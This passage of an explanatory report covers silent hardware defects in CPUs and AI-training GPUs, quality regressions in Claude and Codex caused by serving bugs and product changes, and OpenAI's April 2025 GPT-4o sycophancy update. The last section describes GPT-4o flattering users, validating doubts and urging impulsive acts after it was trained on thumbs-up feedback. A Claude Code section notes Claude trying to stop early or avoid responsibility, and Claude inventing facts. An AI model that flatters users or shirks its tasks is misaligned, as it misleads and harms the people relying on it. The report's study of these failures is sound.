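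ITHICA, a tool developed by Vavelidou and colleagues, avoids this problem. It modifies an ordinary program so that the processor executes many of its instructions twice and compares the results. A defective core can give the same wrong result twice, which the comparison would miss, but with most of the defects in the study, the core's electrical state and recent activity changed enough between the two executions to change the result. In 24% of the errors detected on one group of servers, both results were wrong but different.

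The researchers tried the tool on more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service because they were suspect or known to be defective. When added to a set of Google's test programs, ITHICA's checks found defects in 89 servers. The programs' original checks found defects in 64, including six that ITHICA's checks missed. Tests made from ordinary data-centre programs found 11 beyond those 89, for a total of 100. Because the sample included only servers already under suspicion, the rate of about one in 30 doesn't apply to servers in general.

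Twenty servers received especially thorough testing, more than 2,000 hours each. All of them had failed at least one earlier test by Google or the manufacturer, but the study's tests detected no errors on six of them. A defective processor can evidently pass a very long series of tests, so a clean result is weak evidence that a suspect machine is sound.

Wang and Zhang argue in *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters* that existing defences remain inefficient partly because their assumptions do not fully match practice. One such assumption may be that a defective processor will fail the same test every time an operator runs it.

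### Faulty processors in AI training

Training a large AI model can occupy tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, so even rare defects cause errors regularly. The GPUs repeatedly combine their results, so an error on one can affect the whole model. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Meta that hardware failures occurred every 2.78 hours when it trained a model on 16,000 GPUs, and that about 1.4% of them involved silent data corruption. That is about one case every eight days. Google reported one every week or two in its clusters of AI processors.

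Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from the cluster ByteDance uses to train its models. Thirteen had disrupted a training run, and the other ten had failed offline tests that ran real training workloads.

In one case, the training loss suddenly jumped. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the training data, and a jump can have many causes, including a software bug or an unstable calculation. Engineers restarted training from the same saved state. The second run had a similar jump, but the third and fourth were normal. Six of ten runs had a jump, and it did not always come at the same step. A bug in the code would typically have caused a failure at a consistent point, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. If each run had a 60% chance of a jump, two reruns would both look normal 16% of the time, and an engineer who stopped there might decide the problem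 had gone away.

Other defects caused crashes in correct code. The software counts how many pieces of text each part of the model will receive before distributing them. A defective GPU corrupted this count, and the program crashed several lines later. Engineers usually investigate the software first in such cases and consider the hardware only after days or weeks. This is often reasonable, because software can cause similar symptoms on sound hardware. For example, a compiler bug made Claude models produce wrong words.

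The defects were as selective as those in ordinary processors. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs on matrix multiplication, the most common operation in AI training, using six number formats. All four gave correct answers in both 16-bit formats and wrong answers in at least one of the others. In another experiment, a GPU made errors only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

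Some GPUs made an error every time engineers repeated the work that had exposed the defect, while others made one as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 300 million error-free repetitions to rule out a defect that rare with 95% confidence.

### When the defects appear

Tests before the GPUs went into service caught only a quarter of ByteDance's cases. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to ageing. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they produce errors.

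Vavelidou and colleagues, like others who study ordinary processors, mostly blame manufacturing defects. The dates alone can't show whether a fault came from manufacturing or ageing, because they record when somebody first noticed an error. A GPU could have had a rare defect from the beginning that only showed up after a year of work. Zheng and colleagues found that error rates usually rose once a GPU had begun to fail, which is better evidence for ageing.

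Both explanations are a problem for an operator who relies on testing new hardware. Tests before service found 90% of the known faulty processors at Alibaba and 25% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. The two companies used different hardware, workloads and tests, so the gap may have several causes.

### What monitoring and duplicated computation cost

The most thorough way to detect a wrong result is to repeat every calculation on a different GPU and compare the results. This needs about twice as many GPUs, or three times as many if the operator also wants to know which result is right. Wang and colleagues consider such duplication too expensive for most applications, given how few processors are faulty, though it may suit a small number of critical ones.

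Comparing the results takes time as well. In ByteDance's tests, calculating a checksum after every operation increased the running time by 684%. Calculating checksums only where GPUs exchange data added about 4%, but this could identify only the faulty GPU, not the faulty operation. Detailed monitoring could also hide the fault by changing the timing of the work, and two of the defective GPUs made fewer errors when the researchers monitored them closely.

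Zheng and colleagues' tool, SDCHunter, duplicates the work only after something has gone wrong. It returns to the last reliable saved state and divides the GPUs into two halves that process the same data. If their results differ, a third set of machines can show which half is wrong. The tool then removes the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour. Afterwards, it repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares the results layer by layer to find the defective GPU.

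The healthy half works like a canary's control group, except that both halves receive identical input. No statistical test is necessary, because a single differing bit shows that something is wrong.

This requires healthy GPUs to agree to the last bit, which they normally don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. ByteDance fixed the order of these operations in all its training, and found that this changed the speed by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Without these precautions, repeating the work on fewer GPUs could change the loss more than a defective GPU did.

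The researchers compared SDCHunter with other methods on real defective GPUs and on injected faults, which they created by changing numbers during training:

| Method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | Not tested |
| Standard hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Not tested |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for revealing inputs | 37.5% | Not reported |
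| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% | Not reported |
| Watching the loss and gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| Checking training statistics against calculated limits | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

The standard tests missed well over 60% of the real defective GPUs. Hardware Sentinel also did much worse than Meta's results suggest, because the corruption had already occurred by the time anything unusual appeared in the GPUs' logs.

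SDCHunter's 100% may be overstated because the percentages appear to be based on the 40 defective GPUs that SDCHunter itself had identified in production, which would exclude any it missed. This selection may also understate how well the standard tests perform, if some defective GPUs had already failed those tests and never reached a training run.

The injected faults provide a separate check, but they don't closely resemble real ones. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from normal by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Monitoring only the loss can evidently miss fairly large disturbances. But a real defect may affect a single circuit in one GPU and repeat the same kind of error for weeks, and random changes across the model can't show the effect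 of such a defect.

According to Zheng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that faults can make a model's internal parameters drift badly while its loss curve looks unaffected. SDCHunter starts its search only after an alarm such as a crash or a jump in the loss, so it would not investigate such drift. Zheng and colleagues hope to check every training step by calculating signatures while data moves between GPUs, when the extra work might add almost no time.

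## Degraded AI responses from serving and product changes

An AI product can start giving worse answers even though nobody has retrained the model and every processor works correctly. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to produce a response, but the answers also depend on other software. Serving software chooses a machine, runs the calculations and picks each word of the reply. Many products add another layer that attaches instructions to the user's question and decides how much of the earlier conversation to send with it. Companies change both layers often, and a mistake in either can make the same weights produce worse text without raising an error.

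Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes. In August and September 2025, faults in its serving software affected several Claude models. In March and April 2026, the problems were in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The first began on 5 August and affected the model Claude Sonnet 4. Some of its servers were configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. A routing error sent some short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. The postmortem doesn't explain why the configuration was bad for short requests.

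At first, the error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally caused many more short requests to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The error was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

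The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 requests, and 160 of the 20,000 requests (0.8%) are misrouted. If the software routed every request independently, about 148 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. If every follow-up stayed on the same server, eight people would get 20 bad answers each. Anthropic's routing was between these extremes, so a few users could find Claude consistently poor while most saw nothing wrong.

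Misrouting 0.8% of requests would hardly have changed Claude's average performance. Suppose Claude completes 90% of tasks on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones (Anthropic gives no such figures). The overall rate then falls from 90% to 89.92%. Detecting that drop would take about 2.2 million graded answers from each version, by the usual sample-size formula for comparing two rates. With 16% of requests misrouted, the rate falls to 88.4%, and detecting the drop takes about 5,900 answers from each version.

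Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one. This suggests that its earlier evaluations did not pass through the faulty routing, so the bug did not affect their results. Even if it had, noise would probably have hidden an error rate of 0.8%. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

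### How a model picks the next token

The other two bugs affected the step that turns the model's calculations into text. Claude writes a reply one token at a time. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities for the next token.

Suppose the online shop uses Claude to answer customers, and the reply so far is "The delivery charge is five". The probabilities might be:

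| Next token | Probability | Probability if "euros" goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| euros | 90% | 0% |
| pounds | 5% | 56% |
| dollars | 3% | 33% |
| percent | 1% | 11% |
| All others together | 1% | 0% |

The software would occasionally pick nonsense if it drew from the whole list, so Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, and discards the rest. In the example, the first four tokens reach 99%. Developers can adjust the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software should always take the most probable token.

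On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers, which use AI processors designed by Google. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

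Anthropic doesn't give the frequency of these errors, but long outputs would have been affected most. If one token in 100,000 were wrong, an answer of 500 tokens would have a 0.5% chance of containing an error, while a programming session of 50,000 tokens would have a 39% chance. A test made up of short questions would make the fault look much rarer than it was for heavy users.

Software can easily detect this fault by counting Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions. But the release process had no such check, so nothing Anthropic measured would have shown the problem. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters.

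### How the most probable token vanished

The third bug had a longer history. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so each runs on tens of chips or more. Token probabilities are spread across the chips, and the software has to coordinate them to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround for that case.

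The cause was a difference in rounding. The model calculates probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for more precise 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, therefore converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then work with slightly different numbers.

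A simplified example shows how this could remove a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010 at 32 bits, which rounds to about 0.4004 at 16 bits. One step records 0.4010 as the highest probability. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it uses the 16-bit numbers, so it drops the most likely token.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem. Engineers removed the old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem's root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in an operation called approximate top-k.

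Top-k finds the k most probable tokens. The approximate version is faster but makes some mistakes among the least probable of them, where they hardly matter. However, for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If it dropped "euros" while the software was writing the shop's reply, the software would have to choose from the remaining tokens and would name the wrong currency 89% of the time.

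The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. After user reports suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, Anthropic rolled back the change on that model on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

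Anthropic also switched to exact top-k after finding that it was no longer much slower than the approximate version.

Unlike the latent bugs at Google and Fastly, this bug probably became active as soon as the new code reached customers, so a longer bake time alone would not have caught it. The canary failed to detect it because no measured signal changed enough to stand out.

### Why the checks missed all three

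Anthropic already released changes to a small canary group first. It also ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and engineers tried the models. But Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which didn't capture the problems users were reporting.

The serving fault was harder to detect partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When a wrong token appears, the model processes it as part of the text so far and can still continue sensibly. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would mark such a reply as correct, even though a user would see the stray word.

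Privacy rules also limited the investigation. Anthropic restricts when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers knew complaints were increasing online but often lacked the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault.

The bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation rather than evidence of a problem with a particular release. Anthropic received the first complaints in early August but did not open an investigation until late that month.

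Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, disclosed two bugs on 9 September but did not mention the fault that inserted stray characters, which engineers had rolled back a week earlier. It also listed the misrouting as resolved on 4 September. According to the later postmortem, Anthropic began deploying the fix that day and completed the rollout on its own platform on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September.

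Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. Many users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a weaker model at busy times, which the company denied.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three product changes. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had a real basis but that the models were not to blame.

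**Lower reasoning effort.** Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally improves the result but takes longer and uses more tokens. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks.

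Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days after making it.

Anthropic made this choice deliberately and had announced it inside the product. The tests had detected the decline, but the last condition failed because the operator did not act on the evidence. A health gate based on response times would have scored the release as an improvement.

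**Lost reasoning.** Claude Code sends the earlier conversation to the model again with each new user message. Anthropic's servers cache it temporarily to avoid processing all of it from scratch, but they clear the cache after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returning to a session with 900,000 tokens might spend a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

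On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer returns after lunch, and Claude works out that it must not rename a certain file because another program reads it. Two requests later, the bug has deleted that reasoning. The conversation still records Claude's actions but not the reasons for them, so Claude may rename the file or investigate the same question again. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was running a command, the bug deleted even the reasoning behind the current task.

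The change was meant to save computing work, but the deletions also altered the conversation on each turn, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A staff-only experiment with message queues made it hard to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so short continuous tests could not trigger it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

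Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The comparison covers only one bug that engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how often such reviews would catch bugs.

Opus 4.7 tends to write long replies. When Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that the product sends to the model before the user's own. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

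During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The original tests did not include the measurement that revealed the problem. A 3% drop is also easy to miss. Detecting a fall in Claude's success rate from 70% to 67%, for example, would take about 3,800 tasks for each version under the standard formula, although giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size, and a 3% drop on one evaluation doesn't mean that all programming work became 3% worse. Anthropic also released the instruction on the same day as a new model, so users who noticed a change could reasonably have blamed the model.

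Each change affected different sessions on a different schedule, so the combined effect again looked like broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers receive, and to test every system prompt change on a wide set of evaluations for each model. It also plans to use gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (bake time) for changes that might make Claude less capable.

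### What one engineer's logs showed

The best-known complaint came from a GitHub account. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account to Stella Laurenzo, who leads AI work at the chip company AMD. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. She supported the complaint with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions.

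*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which an engineer published under the name benvanik, contains an analysis with the same totals. Claude wrote the analysis from the engineer's logs of four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The analysis is independent of Anthropic's staff, but one person's work is a narrow sample, and Claude is the model whose behavior is in question.

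The clearest result concerns how often Claude read files before changing them:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Claude is presumably more likely to break something when it edits a file without reading it, as a programmer is. The engineer also interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 actions in late March, up from 0.9 in the first period.

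But most of the fall came before the changes that Anthropic later named. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so a change of model may explain part of the fall. The engineer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects.

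Two other figures in the analysis are weaker evidence than they appear. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the engineer built it in response to such incidents, so it may not have been running earlier. The analysis also reports an 80-fold increase in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But it counts 5,608 messages from the engineer in February, and each message should produce at least one request. The February request count is therefore probably incomplete, which would exaggerate the increase.

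The analysis attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. Anthropic began hiding the text of Claude's reasoning in early March, so benvanik estimated its length from an attached signature, which had closely tracked the length while both were visible. The estimate fell from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. This supports the complaint that Claude reasoned less, but hiding the text can't have caused this drop, which happened before March.

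The analysis also suggests, on thin evidence, that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. The estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours, the opposite of what users had suspected, and the highest hourly estimate came from only 13 blocks of reasoning.

Cherny, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, confirmed part of the complaint. He wrote that he had read five of a user's conversations and that all of them used high effort, so the lower default was not responsible. Claude Code normally lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as the version of a payment interface, it had produced no reasoning. Cherny suggested a setting that gives every turn a fixed reasoning allowance. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results.

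The postmortem does not mention this problem. InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, though the postmortem doesn't verify every claim. That seems right for the symptoms from March onwards, but the three causes don't explain the February decline or the turns on which Claude didn't reason.

### Criticism of the delay

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. In a LeadDev article, Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive at a software consultancy, called the postmortem constructive but pointed out the delay. Anthropic's executives had at first attributed the complaints to changes the company had announced and made partly at users' request. Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) that some customers felt "gaslit" and that some said they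 had cancelled their subscriptions.

Many also suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse to save computing power because it was running short. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the decline had specific technical causes. The suspicion had some basis, since lower reasoning effort does save computing power. But the bug that lost Claude's reasoning fits the suspicion poorly, because it made Anthropic's servers do more work.

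Outside measurements didn't establish how much worse the product had become. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. The figures measure different things, and Veracode's comparison of models can't isolate a fault in Claude Code.

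### Similar reports about OpenAI's products

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its competitor to Claude Code. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behavior, and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. New features encouraged some of the shifts in behavior. One such feature was compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that work can continue.

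At least one fault remained after that investigation. According to John Zachary Fitch, a Codex user, a security change released on 1 October removed settings that tell other programs where to find the code libraries they need. Without those settings, programs started by Codex often used a different library and ran much more slowly instead of failing. The model itself did not change. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

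A user can also receive answers from a different model than expected, sometimes by design. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that requests its automated systems mistake for risky security work may go to an older model, GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex user reported in February 2026 that the tool had become slower and felt different, and that its logs named GPT-5.2 instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. The user suspected the security rule but did not establish the cause. InfoQ reports a related complaint from Claude Code users that the tool passes more subtasks than they expect to the cheaper Haiku model. One user warned that in an automated process, the resulting errors might not become visible until three tasks later.

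In August 2026, users in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported that ChatGPT showed the name of the large model they had selected while a smaller one wrote the answers. One user found "gpt-5.5-mini" in a data field that records which model responded. If that field was accurate, OpenAI could detect the mismatch by comparing the name in it with the name of the selected model, without judging the quality of the answers.

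## The GPT-4o sycophancy update and other behavioral regressions

A company can also make an AI product worse by retraining the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

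Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. If the owner of the online shop proposes tripling the delivery charges, a sycophantic model might praise the plan without mentioning that it would drive customers away. The reply arrives quickly, raises no error and pleases the owner, so an ordinary health gate would not detect the problem.

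### From training to rollback

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on examples of good responses, then training it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

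The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the total scores are

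candid: 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.2w.

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. If one change gives feedback a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If a second change adds another 0.2, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74. A team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong with either. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

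Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

- **Offline evaluations** tested the model on prepared prompts for mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness.
- **Expert testing** consisted of experienced staff talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage.

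OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, spreading the work over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

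### Why the A/B test approved it

An A/B test works like a canary with a control group. It can stop a release if users respond worse to the new version, but here they responded better. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of the old version's rated answers and 82% of the new version's. By the usual sample-size formula, about 6,000 rated answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference, and the operator would conclude that the release was an improvement. Unlike a gray failure, which leaves the monitored signal unchanged, this regression improved it, so collecting more data would only have strengthened the case for release.

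The test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it by thumbs-up ratings too. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good.

OpenAI later wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records only the first reaction, so it can reflect the shop owner's pleasure at being praised today but not any regret about the new delivery charges next month.

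Researchers already knew about this risk. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, so the best evidence on how people react to sycophancy comes from experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

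In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

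The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version in points on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying style | Imagined conflict, varying source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
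| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Whether the replies were warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict, so making a sycophantic model sound less gushing probably would not remove this harm.

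These results support OpenAI's explanation, with two reservations. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, while OpenAI could measure whether they did. They also compared a model that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. OpenAI compared a model that was already fairly agreeable with a more agreeable one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to that comparison. They used prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no instructions about personality. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week. A separate group of 198 used them for feedback on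 emails.

In the discussions, people rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. But they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. In the writing study, the four versions made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails. If this pattern held for GPT-4o, extra flattery should have done little to improve its results in OpenAI's A/B test.

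However, the study was probably too small to rule out a modest gain. It had about 50 people per version and, judging by its margins of error, would often miss a difference of less than a third of a point. An A/B test on even a small share of ChatGPT's users could detect a much smaller difference. The prompts changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement.

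Obvious flattery can also backfire. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), many participants became sceptical of a model that both complimented them and adapted to their opinions, and some compared it to a "yes man". When the model adapted in a neutral tone, people were more likely to mistake its agreement for genuine support.

Ratings from a real product also show why training on thumbs data is risky. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to favourably rate conversations with Claude that might weaken their judgment or control over their decisions. Each rating covered a whole conversation, though, and the data can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

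People clearly tend to rate agreement above criticism. There is weaker evidence that they reward extra flattery from an already agreeable model, and OpenAI's unpublished test may be the largest piece of that evidence.

### The testers who noticed

A competing explanation puts more of the blame on how OpenAI made its decision. The metrics were misleading, but some people who had talked to the model knew that something was wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of the same name, Willison (2025) says the biggest miss was that OpenAI trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over these people. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled because A/B testing showed that users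 kept coming back.

In OpenAI's defence, the warning was vague. Testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and blocking a release over any doubt could stop many good updates. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 9 harmful and 27 harmless ones, so three quarters of their warnings would be false. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers object to updates that turn out well.

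But OpenAI could have followed up on the testers' unease with a more specific test before deciding whether to release the update. For example, it could have had people or another model grade a sample of answers from the A/B test for sycophancy. If the new version had raised the share of sycophantic answers from 5% to 10%, about 430 graded answers from each version would have been enough to detect the increase. Grading that many would have been little work for a company with hundreds of millions of users, even if grading errors raised the number needed.

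OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Leaving it out of the release tests was itself a decision, so the two explanations overlap.

A slower rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to read what users were saying about the update. A rollout to 1% of ChatGPT's users would still have reached roughly five million people a week, and the same complaints would probably have appeared while the other 99% kept the old version.

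### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers, consider an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account of the incident, it had promised to offer a choice of default personalities and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

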